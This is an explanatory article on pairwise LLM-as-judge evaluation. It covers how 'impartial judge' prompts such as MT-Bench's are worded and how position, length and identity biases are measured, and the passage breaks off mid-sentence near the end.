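# Impartiality instructions in LLM-as-judge pairwise evaluation: how the prompts are written and whether they reduce bias

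## What is a pairwise LLM judge, and what would it mean for it to be impartial?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that evaluates the outputs of language models, including its own. In a pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question and two responses, and it picks the better response or, if the prompt allows, declares a tie. Researchers and AI companies use these verdicts to rank and train models. The prompt usually tells the judge to be impartial and to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether these instructions change the verdicts.

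Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give a typical example in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that made the method popular. They asked two small chatbots what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. One chatbot repeated three times, in slightly different words, that the money supply would increase. The other explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, read both conversations under the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", wrote a short explanation and chose B, the chatbot that had given real examples.

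Prompts differ in the verdicts they allow. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a two-option form, in which one response must win, a three-option form that adds a tie, and a four-option form that splits the tie into "both good" and "both bad". An LLM judge does the same job as a visitor to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a prompt and see answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor has similar options, with four buttons (A, B, tie, both bad), and the site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the visitor votes (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

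### Comparing two responses or grading one

The main alternative to pairwise judging is single-answer grading, where the judge sees one response and gives it a score, often from 1 to 10. Grading 20 models on one question takes 20 calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes 190, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Sorting the models would take far fewer comparisons, but it assumes transitivity, meaning that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X also beats Z. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that LLM judges sometimes violate this assumption. Several well-known benchmarks need fewer comparisons because they compare each model with a single fixed baseline.

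The extra calls make pairwise judging more sensitive. Two decent answers scored separately may both get an 8, and Zheng and colleagues warned that single grades can miss small differences and may drift when someone replaces the judge model. Raters also disagree about what a 6 means. But putting two responses side by side magnifies unimportant differences as well as important ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that features such as an assertive tone sway pairwise verdicts more easily than scores.

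The two methods can also contradict each other within one judge. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, note that a judge may score one response 5 and another 4 and still fail to prefer the higher-scoring one reliably in a direct comparison. And there are hybrids. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, present an open-source library whose default judge sees both responses at once but gives each its own score from 0 to 10. The library then converts the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ into a probability that B is better:

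$$P(B \text{ better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3(s_B - s_A)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives B about 71%.

### Why models took over much of the judging

Many requests that people make to chatbots have no correct answer that a program could check a response against. For example, MT-Bench, the test set that Zheng and colleagues built, includes a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Older automatic metrics count the words an output shares with a reference text, and they do badly on stories and other open-ended writing, where a good answer may share few words with the reference.

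People can judge a blog post, but they are slow and expensive. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, experienced professionals compared work products in their own fields, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The LLM judges that Lushtaku and colleagues tested on ordinary chatbot prompts cost between 25 cents and about four dollars per thousand verdicts. The tasks are too different for the ratio to mean much, but the gap is wide enough to explain why a team that wants to test a new model every week would rather use an LLM judge.

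A judge's verdicts have several uses. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval (805 instructions) and Arena-Hard (500 harder ones) turn them into win rates and leaderboards. Developers use them to choose between versions of a model during development. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge's preferences replace human ones as the training signal. A judge can also pick the best of several outputs before anyone sees them. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 choose among four attempts at each task, and *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes coding agents in which a judge ranks candidate patches before the system runs them. The harm a bias does depends on the use. On a leaderboard, it moves a model up or down a few ranks, while in training it teaches the model to produce more of whatever the judge happens to like.

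### How often judges agree with people

The case for LLM judges has rested on their agreement with human raters. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers that six models gave to the MT-Bench questions. When both judgments named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Random choice would give 50%. The result is still cited, although GPT-4 and all six models are long out of date.

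A judge can agree with humans more often than they agree with each other without judging any better than they do. If every voter sides with the majority 90% of the time, independently of the others, two voters will agree 82% of the time. A judge that always gives the majority answer will agree with any one voter 90% of the time. Its agreement is higher only because its answers are less noisy than a single person's.

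The 85% also leaves out hard cases, because it excludes ties. With ties included, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on 66% of first-turn answers, and the humans agreed with each other on 63% (chance is 33% here). GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie when its two verdicts conflicted, so the 85% excludes the pairs on which the order of the responses decided the verdict. Agreement also rose from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so a judge can look good because the models it compares differ widely in quality.

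More recent figures, on stronger models, are lower. In GDPval, an automated grader that OpenAI built on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, against 70.8% between experts. That measure gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other names a winner. Lushtaku and colleagues used crowd votes on 20 strong models and reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

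Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their prompted judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17. For a two-way choice with both answers equally common, 0.17 would correspond to agreeing about 58% of the time, and the old 85% would correspond to 0.70. The drop is large, but the researchers themselves reached only about 0.2 when they annotated 200 instructions by hand. When two strong models answer an ordinary question, people often have little basis for agreeing on which answer is better.

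By contrast, the automated rater in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks with clear right answers, matched human raters 96.2% of the time, while the humans matched each other 99.8% of the time. The rater checks separate pass/fail criteria, such as whether a computed value is correct. Much of the disagreement in pairwise judging therefore probably comes from the questions and how close the responses are, and less of it from judges failing to understand what they read.

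None of these figures measures impartiality. Human raters are drawn to superficial traits such as length and tone, so a judge with the same weakness would agree with them more often.

### Impartiality as invariance

In everyday use, "impartial" is praise, but philosophers often start from a more minimal definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Impartiality* (2002) characterises an impartial choice as one that a certain sort of consideration does not influence. On this view, calling someone impartial requires saying between whom and in what respect. A hiring committee, for example, should be impartial between candidates with respect to age but not merit, which it is there to assess.

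Carried over to an LLM judge, this gives a condition that experimenters can check. Change something that has no bearing on the quality of either response, and the verdict should stay the same. Zhao and colleagues define bias along these lines, as a systematic shift of verdicts in answer to irrelevant cues. The word "systematic" matters because a judge may give different verdicts on two runs of an identical prompt, and that alone is noise. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) therefore states the condition for expected values. For a judge that gives scores, it is

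$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

where $x$ is the input, $s$ the score, and $T$ any change that preserves the factual content and logic of the answer. In the pairwise case, the probability that the judge picks a given response should be the same before and after the change.

This is a weak demand, because a judge can meet it and still choose badly. The encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who has promised an heirloom to one of two sons, then tosses a coin to decide who gets it. The toss is impartial but wrong, because it ignores the promise. Similarly, a judge that picked at random would favour no position, length or name, but it would be useless. Being impartial about one feature also doesn't make a judge impartial about others. For example, a judge that always chose the longer response would be perfectly impartial about order.

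Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One response reads "Ten minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." The other reads "Three minutes is plenty." The ten-minute response is better, so a competent judge picks it.

If we swap the order so that the three-minute response comes first, the judge should still pick the ten-minute one, because the swap doesn't change the facts about eggs. Its verdict will change from A to B only because the letters refer to positions. A judge with position bias tends to prefer a response because of its position in the prompt. Order is the most clearly irrelevant of these features, since the experimenter sets it after both responses exist and it therefore cannot carry any information about which is better.

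An impartial judge should also prefer the same response when the two texts stay in place but their labels are swapped, so that the top one is "Assistant B". Label bias is a tendency to prefer whichever response carries a certain neutral label. Most prompts always label the top response "A", so a preference for that label looks the same as a preference for the top position. Telling them apart requires changing the labels independently of position.

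If the verdict changes when the neutral labels are replaced with the names of real models, one famous and one obscure, the judge shows identity bias, a change in judgment caused by being told which model or kind of author wrote a response. (Li and colleagues, in their survey, call the effect of removing model names "compassion fade".) The comparison is supposed to find out which model is better, and a verdict that relies on reputation partly repeats what people already believed. If the goal were only to cook the egg, a judge that cannot tell whether ten minutes is right might reasonably trust the model with the better record.

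Self-preference is a related bias that can occur even when the responses carry no names. It is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of its model family, more than their quality warrants. Zheng and colleagues called it self-enhancement bias. The definition has to account for quality because a strong model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. This bias is also the hardest to state as invariance. Swapping two responses is easy, but as Zheng and colleagues observed, it is hard to rewrite a response in another model's style without changing its quality.

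A judge shows length bias, also called verbosity bias, when it prefers longer (or shorter) responses beyond what their content merits. Suppose the three-minute response gains four sentences that only repeat its claim. It is no better than before, so a judge that switches to it shows length bias. Now suppose the ten-minute response instead gains a sentence saying that very large eggs need a minute or two more. This makes it more useful, and a judge that prefers it for its usefulness has made no mistake. If the user had asked for just a number, the same sentence would count against it. Unlike order, which never matters, length sometimes comes with differences that matter, so somebody has to decide what the content merits before calling a preference for the longer response a bias. A judge that took "ignore length" to mean "ignore the extra detail" would follow the instruction but judge worse.

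## What does the standard "impartial judge" prompt say, and what is each sentence for?

Much of the wording in today's judge prompts comes from two prompts that one group of researchers published in 2023. In March they released Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, with a blog post in which they prompted GPT-4 to compare Vicuna's answers with those of other chatbots. In June, Zheng and colleagues expanded the blog post into the MT-Bench paper and rewrote the prompt.

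*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reprints the Vicuna template. The template shows the question and two responses, labelled "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", followed by the instructions. The judge has to rate the responses' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and give each an overall score from 1 to 10. The first line of its output must contain only the two scores. The template mentions fairness only in the instructions for the explanation that follows. The judge should write this explanation while "avoiding any potential bias" and making sure that the order of the responses does not affect its judgment.

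When the judge gives its scores before its explanation, the explanation cannot improve them, because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and each token depends only on the text before it. Wang, Li and colleagues moved the explanation to the front and left the rest of the wording almost unchanged. On 80 questions, GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human raters rose from 52.7% to 56.5%, and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 52.6%. GPT-4's gain is only about three questions, so the reason for the change is more convincing than the result.

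The MT-Bench prompt also tells the judge to explain its decision before giving it. It replaces the scores with a choice between A, B and a tie, and moves the instructions to the system message, the part of the input where a developer sets the model's task. It adds the role of an impartial judge, puts the instruction about response order in its own sentence, and adds sentences about response length and assistant names.

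Other researchers then copied the prompt. RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score or compare responses, uses the same text without the option of a tie. Each RewardBench pair has a response that counts as the better one, so a tie would never be correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) print this version, taken from the benchmark's official repository, in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) still used the sentences on order, length and names in its main experiment, two and a half years after MT-Bench.

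### The MT-Bench prompt, sentence by sentence

Zheng and colleagues describe several ways in which early judges failed, and most of the prompt's sentences match one of these failures, though the paper does not explain the sentences one by one. Some sentences state a goal, such as not being influenced by length, and others give a procedure, such as writing an explanation before the verdict. A reader can see from the output whether the judge wrote an explanation, but can rarely tell from a single output whether length influenced the judge.

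The prompt opens with "Please act as an impartial judge". This tells the model which job to do, which matters because the input also contains a user's question that the model could answer instead. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues altered how models process the two responses, some models answered the user's question instead of comparing the responses. The word "impartial" adds a goal but does not specify which features of the responses the judge should disregard, so the later sentences have to do that.

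The prompt then gives the criteria. The better assistant is the one that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, and the judge should consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". Without such a list, each judge would apply its own standard. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives an example of a bad prompt that merely asks which response is better, and the first problem it lists is the lack of criteria. The MT-Bench list sets no weights, so the judge still has to decide whether an accurate but dull answer beats a creative one with a mistake. The list adds depth and creativity to the Vicuna list. Depth and detail usually take more words, so asking for them partly conflicts with the later instruction not to let length influence the evaluation.

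The judge must then compare the responses and "provide a short explanation", so that the verdict can draw on the comparison and people can read why the judge decided as it did. However, a readable explanation can hide a bias. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred the first answer, saying that it was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics. When the researchers swapped the answers, GPT-4 gave the same reasons for preferring the other one. Each explanation sounds sensible on its own, so a reader would need to see both to notice the bias.

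The sentence on order is meant to prevent that failure. It starts with "Avoid any position biases" and instructs the judge to ensure that the order does not influence its decision, but it gives no method for doing so. The judge receives the responses in one order only, so it cannot compare its verdict with the one it would have given in the other order. A human judge could at least put the two texts side by side and reread them in reverse.

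The sentence on length reads "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Zheng and colleagues had found that some judges preferred padded answers. They took an answer about the central dogma of molecular biology that listed two processes, and added a reworded copy of each item. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, preferred the padded version, which GPT-3.5 described as more detailed, while GPT-4 detected the repetition.

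This sentence also states a goal. It makes no exception for cases where length affects quality, and it leaves unclear whether the judge may mark down a response for rambling. The researchers' prompt for grading a single answer keeps the impartial role and the request for objectivity but, oddly, omits this sentence. Padding can still bias a judge that sees only one response, though order and labels cannot.

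"Do not favor certain names of the assistants" is the hardest sentence to interpret. It states a goal, but it could refer to either of two biases. The only names in the prompt are "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", so read literally, the sentence addresses label bias. Zheng and colleagues had some reason to worry about this, since Claude-v1 seemed to favor the label "Assistant A". The sentence could also be aimed at identity bias, which *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) illustrates by attributing one answer to GPT-4 and the other to the much weaker Llama-7B. But the MT-Bench prompt never shows real model names, so a judge could learn them only if a response mentioned which model wrote it.

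"Be as objective as possible" is a catch-all for biases that the prompt does not list, such as favoring a confident tone, and it leaves the judge to identify them.

The last instruction tells the judge to print its verdict as A, B or C in double square brackets, with C for a tie. The brackets let a program find the verdict in a text where the letter A may occur dozens of times. Judgments that don't follow the format are unusable. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark of pairs in which one response is correct and the other is not, reports that one specialised judge gave no valid verdict in about a third of 700 judgments, with outputs such as "10/10" and "3".

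The tie option lets the judge avoid picking a winner when neither response is better. Without it, the judge has to choose between equal responses on irrelevant grounds, such as which came first. The option works in the simplest case, as Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie between two identical answers. But it can also hide position bias. JudgeBench tested a small model, Mistral-7B, with a prompt that didn't allow ties, and the model chose the first response in 624 of 700 judgments. With a prompt that allowed ties, it declared one in 618 of 700. No pair in the benchmark deserved a tie, so the second set of verdicts was as useless as the first, although it looks far less biased.

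### Versions for mathematics and for longer conversations

Zheng and colleagues also wrote versions of the prompt for questions with a right answer, because the responses it was judging could mislead GPT-4. In one example, a man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. The two assistants answered $115 and $295. GPT-4 worked out the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, added them up to $295, and declared the second assistant right. When the researchers gave it the problem without the responses, it answered $280.

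One version tells the judge to first solve the problem step by step, then compare both answers with its own and correct any mistakes. Another adds a reference answer for comparison, which GPT-4 generated in a separate call before it saw the responses. Both versions limit the criteria to correctness and helpfulness, which removes the request for depth and detail.

The researchers tried the three prompts on ten maths questions, with each pair in both orders, and counted how often GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer. It did so in 14 of 20 judgments with the default prompt, 6 of 20 when it solved the problem first, and 3 of 20 with the reference answer. The sample is tiny, but the drop is large. Solving first helped less than the reference answer because the responses were still in view, and GPT-4 often repeated their mistakes in its own solution. The prompts differ mainly in the procedure and the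 information they give the judge. Their sentences on order, length and names are the same, so those sentences cannot explain the improvement.

Each MT-Bench question has a follow-up, so the judge has to keep track of two questions and four responses. When the researchers split the two turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier response that a follow-up referred to. They then put both conversations in one prompt, with all of Assistant A's conversation before all of Assistant B's, which greatly reduced this problem. This version repeats the default prompt's instructions word for word. The paper says it also tells the judge to focus on the second question, but the pairwise prompt in the appendix contains no such sentence.

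### What other judges kept and dropped

JudgeBench reprints the official prompts of nine judges, and not all of them use the MT-Bench wording. Three include an instruction to disregard the order of the responses, and only one of those extends this to length and names.

The company Skywork trained a pair of judge models, also called Skywork, for pairwise evaluation. Their prompt copies all three sentences that state the goals but drops the main procedure. It asks for the verdict directly, without an explanation or the option of a tie.

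The other two prompts that mention order reuse the Vicuna wording. ChatEval, in which several copies of a model discuss the responses before scoring them, asks for the explanation before the scores. JudgeLM, another specially trained judge, asks for the scores first, as the original does. Because the scores came first, JudgeBench could stop JudgeLM after 16 tokens to leave more room for the responses. JudgeLM therefore produced no explanation, which is the part of the output that the template's request for fairness is attached to.

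Arena-Hard's prompt departs further from MT-Bench's, although some of the same researchers built both benchmarks. It keeps the opening words about an impartial judge but drops the sentences on order, length, names and objectivity. Instead, the judge must write its own answer to every question before judging, then look for mistakes and missing information in the responses. The judge chooses among five verdicts, from A being significantly better to B being significantly better.

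Arena-Hard also treats length differently from the MT-Bench sentence, which tells the judge to disregard it. The Arena-Hard prompt tells the judge to consider whether a response is concise, defined as "clear and not verbose or excessive". If two responses contain the same information but one is twice as long, the judge should prefer the shorter one under Arena-Hard and neither under MT-Bench.

The simplest prompt in the collection is "Vanilla" from JudgeBench, which credits it to AlpacaFarm. It asks for the better output, forbids explanations and ties, and does not mention fairness. GPT-4o scored 51% on JudgeBench with this prompt and 57% with Arena-Hard's, compared with 50% for random guessing. The two prompts differ in many ways, so the gain cannot be attributed to any single difference.

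| Prompt | Disregard order? | Disregard length? | Disregard names? | Explanation | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Yes | No | No | After the scores | Equal scores |
| MT-Bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before the verdict | Yes |
| RewardBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before the verdict | No |
| Skywork | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| ChatEval | Yes | No | No | Before the scores | Equal scores |
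| JudgeLM | Yes | No | No | After the scores | Equal scores |
| Arena-Hard | No | No, asks for concision | No | Before the verdict | Yes |
| Vanilla | No | No | No | Forbidden | No |

Some prompts try to make the judge fairer by telling it what to look at. The prompt for Prometheus 2, a specially trained judge, calls the model a "fair judge assistant" and tells it to apply a given rubric strictly. Google's evaluation service has the judge assess each response on its own before comparing them. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), which introduced the LLMBar test set, added a short list of general rules, such as giving priority to whether a response "honestly executes the instruction". The rules improved accuracy in almost every setting tested. A rule like this may reduce the influence of superficial features such as tone and length without naming them,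 by directing the judge to check whether the response follows the instruction.

### From a sentence to a bias warning

By 2026 some researchers were writing much longer instructions. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate warning for each of seven biases. The standard prompt it uses as a baseline already tells the judge to "avoid any potential bias" and to be as objective as possible. The experiment therefore compares a specific warning with a general one, and gives little evidence of how either would compare with no instruction.

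The warning about position has four numbered rules. The first two set criteria: whether each output carries out the instruction, and whether it contains more or less than the instruction asks for. The third defines position bias as a tendency to favour whichever output comes first, and states that the position is arbitrary, that it "carries NO information about quality", and that either output is equally likely to be better. The last tells the judge to assess each output on its own merits, and to reconsider if it finds itself leaning towards the first one "by default".

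Unlike the MT-Bench sentence, this instruction includes a definition, a reason and an action for the judge to take. The reason is true in a swap test, where each response appears once in each position. Telling the judge to reconsider is closer to a procedure than anything in the MT-Bench prompt about order, but it depends on the judge detecting that it is leaning. The same prompt forbids explanations, so any reconsidering has to happen in the model's reasoning before it answers, and the answer won't show whether it happened.

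The position warning also covers only bias towards the first output. In the tests by Wang, Li and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to favour the first response but ChatGPT the second, so a judge like ChatGPT would be warned against the wrong bias. The warning changes the criteria too. The standard prompt, as printed, uses factual correctness, while the warning mentions following instructions and being helpful. If a judge is more consistent when given the warning, the new criteria may be part of the reason.

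The warning about verbosity is more precise than "ignore length". According to it, more steps do not make an answer more correct, the judge should not penalise a short answer or reward one for showing more work, and only the final mathematical answer counts. This removes the ambiguity in the MT-Bench sentence by specifying what to judge instead of length. That is possible because the test consists of maths problems, which have a final answer to check, whereas a travel blog post does not.

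The other five warnings concern claims about what most people prefer, a positive tone, academic citations, confident language and polished formatting. Several warn against both favouring and penalising an answer. The one on citations, for example, says that fake references do not make an answer more correct, and that the judge should not penalise an answer for lacking sources or sounding unsure. None of the seven concerns the assistants' names.

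### What guides recommend in 2026

The short sentence on order remains standard advice. In the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) says position bias can reach 10 to 15 percentage points and lists four remedies. One is to tell the judge explicitly that order should not influence its evaluation. The others are to judge each pair in both orders, to combine several judges, and to require a detailed rationale before the verdict. Against verbosity bias, Roitman suggests either telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, as Arena-Hard in effect does, or cutting the responses to a fixed length. The book's template for pairwise comparison includes no instruction about order or length, and lists depth of explanation among the criteria.

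Other recent advice omits the sentence. The prompt that *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends has four criteria, including conciseness, each scored from 1 to 5 with a brief justification. The guide criticizes its bad example as prone to position bias, but the recommended prompt doesn't address position directly. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says that addressing position bias requires swapping the responses and averaging the results.

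Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, while a sentence telling the judge to ignore the order costs almost nothing. A team that relies on the sentence alone halves its bill, but if the sentence does not work, the order of the responses will still affect its rankings.

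## How can one tell whether an instruction reduces a bias?

To test whether an instruction to ignore the order of the responses works, a team can run the judge with and without it and compare the position bias. But the instruction can affect two measures of that bias very differently. Rewording a prompt also shifts verdicts a little, whatever the new words mean.

### Counting verdicts in a swap test

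Position bias is usually measured with a swap test, in which the judge sees each pair twice, with the responses in reverse order the second time. Suppose a judge that cannot declare ties compares 100 pairs this way:

| Slot chosen at first | Slot chosen after the swap | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | 45 | Same response wins |
| Second | First | 35 | Same response wins |
| First | First | 15 | First slot wins twice |
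| Second | Second | 5 | Second slot wins twice |

Consistency is the share of pairs for which the same response wins both times, here 80%. The remaining 20% is the conflict rate, which Wang, Li and colleagues used in their 2023 tests.

To find which slot the judge favours, which neither number shows, one can count how often it chose the first slot across all 200 verdicts. Each of the 80 consistent pairs contributes one first-slot verdict, and each of the 15 pairs in the third row contributes two, so the total is 110 out of 200, or 55%. An unbiased judge would choose the first slot 50% of the time, because every response appears once in each slot.

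The signed bias score puts this on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$S = P(\text{prefers target}) - P(\text{prefers non-target})$$

The target is whichever response the bias would favour. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses this score for several biases. For position bias, the target is the response in the first slot, and the score in the example is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

In a different paper with the same main title, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, report consistency as "position consistency" and add a measure of direction called preference fairness. Let $p$ be the number of pairs in which the first slot won twice, and $r$ the number in which the second slot did. The raw score is

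$$PF_{raw} = r \cdot \frac{r}{r+p} - p \cdot \frac{p}{r+p}$$

The researchers then rescale the raw score so that −1 means the judge always chose the first slot and 1 means it always chose the second. In the example, the raw score is 5 × 0.25 − 15 × 0.75 = −10, which becomes −0.10. This equals the signed bias score with the sign reversed, because the raw expression simplifies to $r - p$ and the rescaling divides it by the number of pairs. Without ties, the measure is therefore the difference between the number of conflicts in each direction, divided by the number of pairs, although the researchers present it as an improvement on counting those conflicts. The two scores differ when the judge may declare ties. If it chooses the first slot once and calls a tie once, preference fairness counts this as a full case of favouring the first slot, while the signed score gives it half the weight.

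*Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a third definition, based on pairs with a human preference. The bias is the judge's accuracy when the preferred response comes first minus its accuracy when that response comes second. A judge that picks the first slot both times is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the example again gives 0.10.

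Two judges can be equally consistent but differ in how strongly they favor one slot. Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges on MT-Bench, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus both had a consistency of 70%. Their preference fairness scores were 0.06 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.22 for Claude-3-Opus. Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the second slot in both orders for about 18 and the first slot in both orders for about 12. For Claude-3-Opus, the counts were about 26 and 4. The bias can also depend on the task. Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. If a judge favors different slots on different tasks, its average score could be near zero because the opposite biases cancel.

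### Measuring biases that a swap does not reveal

A swap test cannot reveal length bias or a preference for a certain tone, because swapping two responses changes only their order. Experimenters have to vary the length or tone itself. For example, they can build pairs of equal quality that differ in length, make the longer response the target, and compute the signed bias score.

Another way is to take pairs with a known correct answer, add a cue that might mislead the judge, and measure its accuracy. In their survey, Gu and colleagues use this method for six biases, including length bias, and use consistency only for position bias. Yin and colleagues had a language model add fabricated citations to the wrong answers and left the correct answers unchanged. With the standard prompt, Gemma 4 26B, a small Google model, chose the correct answer in 51% of these pairs.

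That figure alone does not show how much harm the citations did, because the judge might have made some of the same mistakes without them. The robustness rate in *Justice or Prejudice?* deals with this by measuring how often the judge's verdict on a pair stays the same after the researchers introduce the bias. They also run the judge twice without the bias to see how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

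Putting the cue only on wrong answers also hides overcorrection. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% despite being badly biased against citations, so a warning that made the judge overcorrect would look like a complete success. Adding the cue to the correct answer in half of the pairs would expose this bias.

Wei and colleagues measure length bias against human preferences. They take the judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer response and subtract its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter one. If those accuracies are 75% and 60%, the length bias is 0.15. A score of zero means that the judge favors longer responses no more than the human raters did, so a judge that shared the raters' bias towards long answers would appear unbiased.

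### Why one bias gives different numbers on different test sets

A simple model shows how position bias interacts with the quality of the responses. Suppose the judge chooses the first response with probability

$$P(\text{choose first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d+b)}}$$

Here $d$ is how much better the judge finds the first response, and $b$ is how much the judge favors a response for coming first. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of $d$ but does not change $b$. The table shows the results for a response X that is either as good as the other response ($d = 0$) or clearly better ($d = 3$ when X comes first), assuming the two verdicts are independent.

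| Quality gap | Position bias $b$ | X wins when first | X wins when second | Conflict rate | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 56.2% | 43.8% | 50.8% | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 53.0% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 9.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 96.3% | 94.0% | 9.3% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 97.1% | 92.4% | 10.1% | 0.05 |

With a bias of 0.5, moving X from the second slot to the first raises its chance of winning by 24 percentage points when the responses are equally good, but by only 5 points when X is clearly better. The judge is equally biased in both cases, but position has less effect on the clear pair because the difference in quality nearly decides the verdict.

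This is why figures from different test sets are not comparable. If 80% of the pairs in a test set are equal and 20% are clear, this judge will have a conflict rate of 44%. If the proportions are reversed, the rate falls to 19%. A researcher who tested an old prompt on the first set and a new prompt on the second would see the rate drop by 25 percentage points even if the new prompt had no effect.

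As the model predicts, Shi and colleagues found higher consistency when one of the two LLMs being compared was much stronger. Part of this result follows from how they calculated the quality gap. They measured how far an LLM's win rate was from 50%, and counted each conflicting pair as half a win. Many conflicts therefore push the win rate towards 50%, so a large gap is only possible when consistency is high.

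The table also shows that consistency can be a poor way to detect an effect. Most conflicts on equal pairs are random, so an instruction that cut the bias from 0.5 to 0.25 would lower the conflict rate on those pairs only from 53.0% to 50.8%. Few experiments could detect that change, whereas the signed score would fall by half. Consistency works better for judges with little randomness. A judge with none would give conflicting verdicts on exactly the pairs with a gap smaller than $b$, so reducing $b$ would remove conflicts.

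### Running the judge with and without the sentence

Shi and colleagues tested judges on MT-Bench with the benchmark's own prompt, which tells the judge to be impartial and to ignore order. GPT-4 still gave conflicting verdicts on 18% of the pairs. This result does not show whether the instruction reduced the bias, because nobody ran the same judge on the same pairs without it. The conflict rate without the instruction might have been 30%, in which case the instruction helped a great deal. It might also have been 18% or even 10%, in which case the instruction had no effect or made the bias worse.

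To measure an instruction's effect, researchers can run the same judge on the same pairs, in both orders, with and without the instruction. The model, the temperature (which controls how random its output is), the criteria and the output format stay the same. The effect is the difference between the two bias scores, and it should keep its sign. If a warning against the first slot moved the signed score from 0.10 to −0.10, the judge would have replaced a bias toward the first slot with an equal bias toward the second, although its consistency could be unchanged.

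Yin and colleagues come close to this design. They ran the same judges on the same examples with their standard prompt and with each warning, but the prompt with the position warning also changed the criteria.

Comparing published prompts is even less informative, because they can differ in more than the impartiality instruction. Wei and colleagues tested a prompt that repeats the MT-Bench sentences on order, length and names almost word for word, but it also differs from a simpler prompt in the same experiment in its criteria and its instructions about the explanation.

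### Separating bias from noise

If a judge's verdict changes at random between the two orders in a swap test, the pair counts as a conflict even though order had no effect. Experimenters therefore need to know how often the verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated.

Shi and colleagues measured this with repetition stability. They ran each prompt several times, took the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, and averaged over all prompts:

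$$RS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\max_k |C_k^j|}{n_j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $n_j$ is the number of runs of prompt $j$, and $|C_k^j|$ is the number of those runs that gave verdict $k$. The researchers ran each prompt three times, and on MT-Bench the judge had two options, so at least two runs always agreed. Even a judge that tossed a coin would score 0.75 on average.

GPT-4 scored 0.97. With three runs and two options, noise alone would produce a conflict rate equal to twice the difference between the score and 1, which is about 6% here. The actual rate was 18%, which supports the researchers' conclusion that position bias in capable judges is more than random variation. Claude-3-Haiku, a smaller model, scored 0.89, so noise alone would produce a conflict rate of about 22%. Its actual rate was 43%. It is not obvious how an instruction to ignore order could remove the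 conflicts that come from noise.

Noise has the opposite effect on the signed score. Wei and colleagues model it as a probability $q$ that the judge's verdict flips at random, and recover the underlying accuracy with

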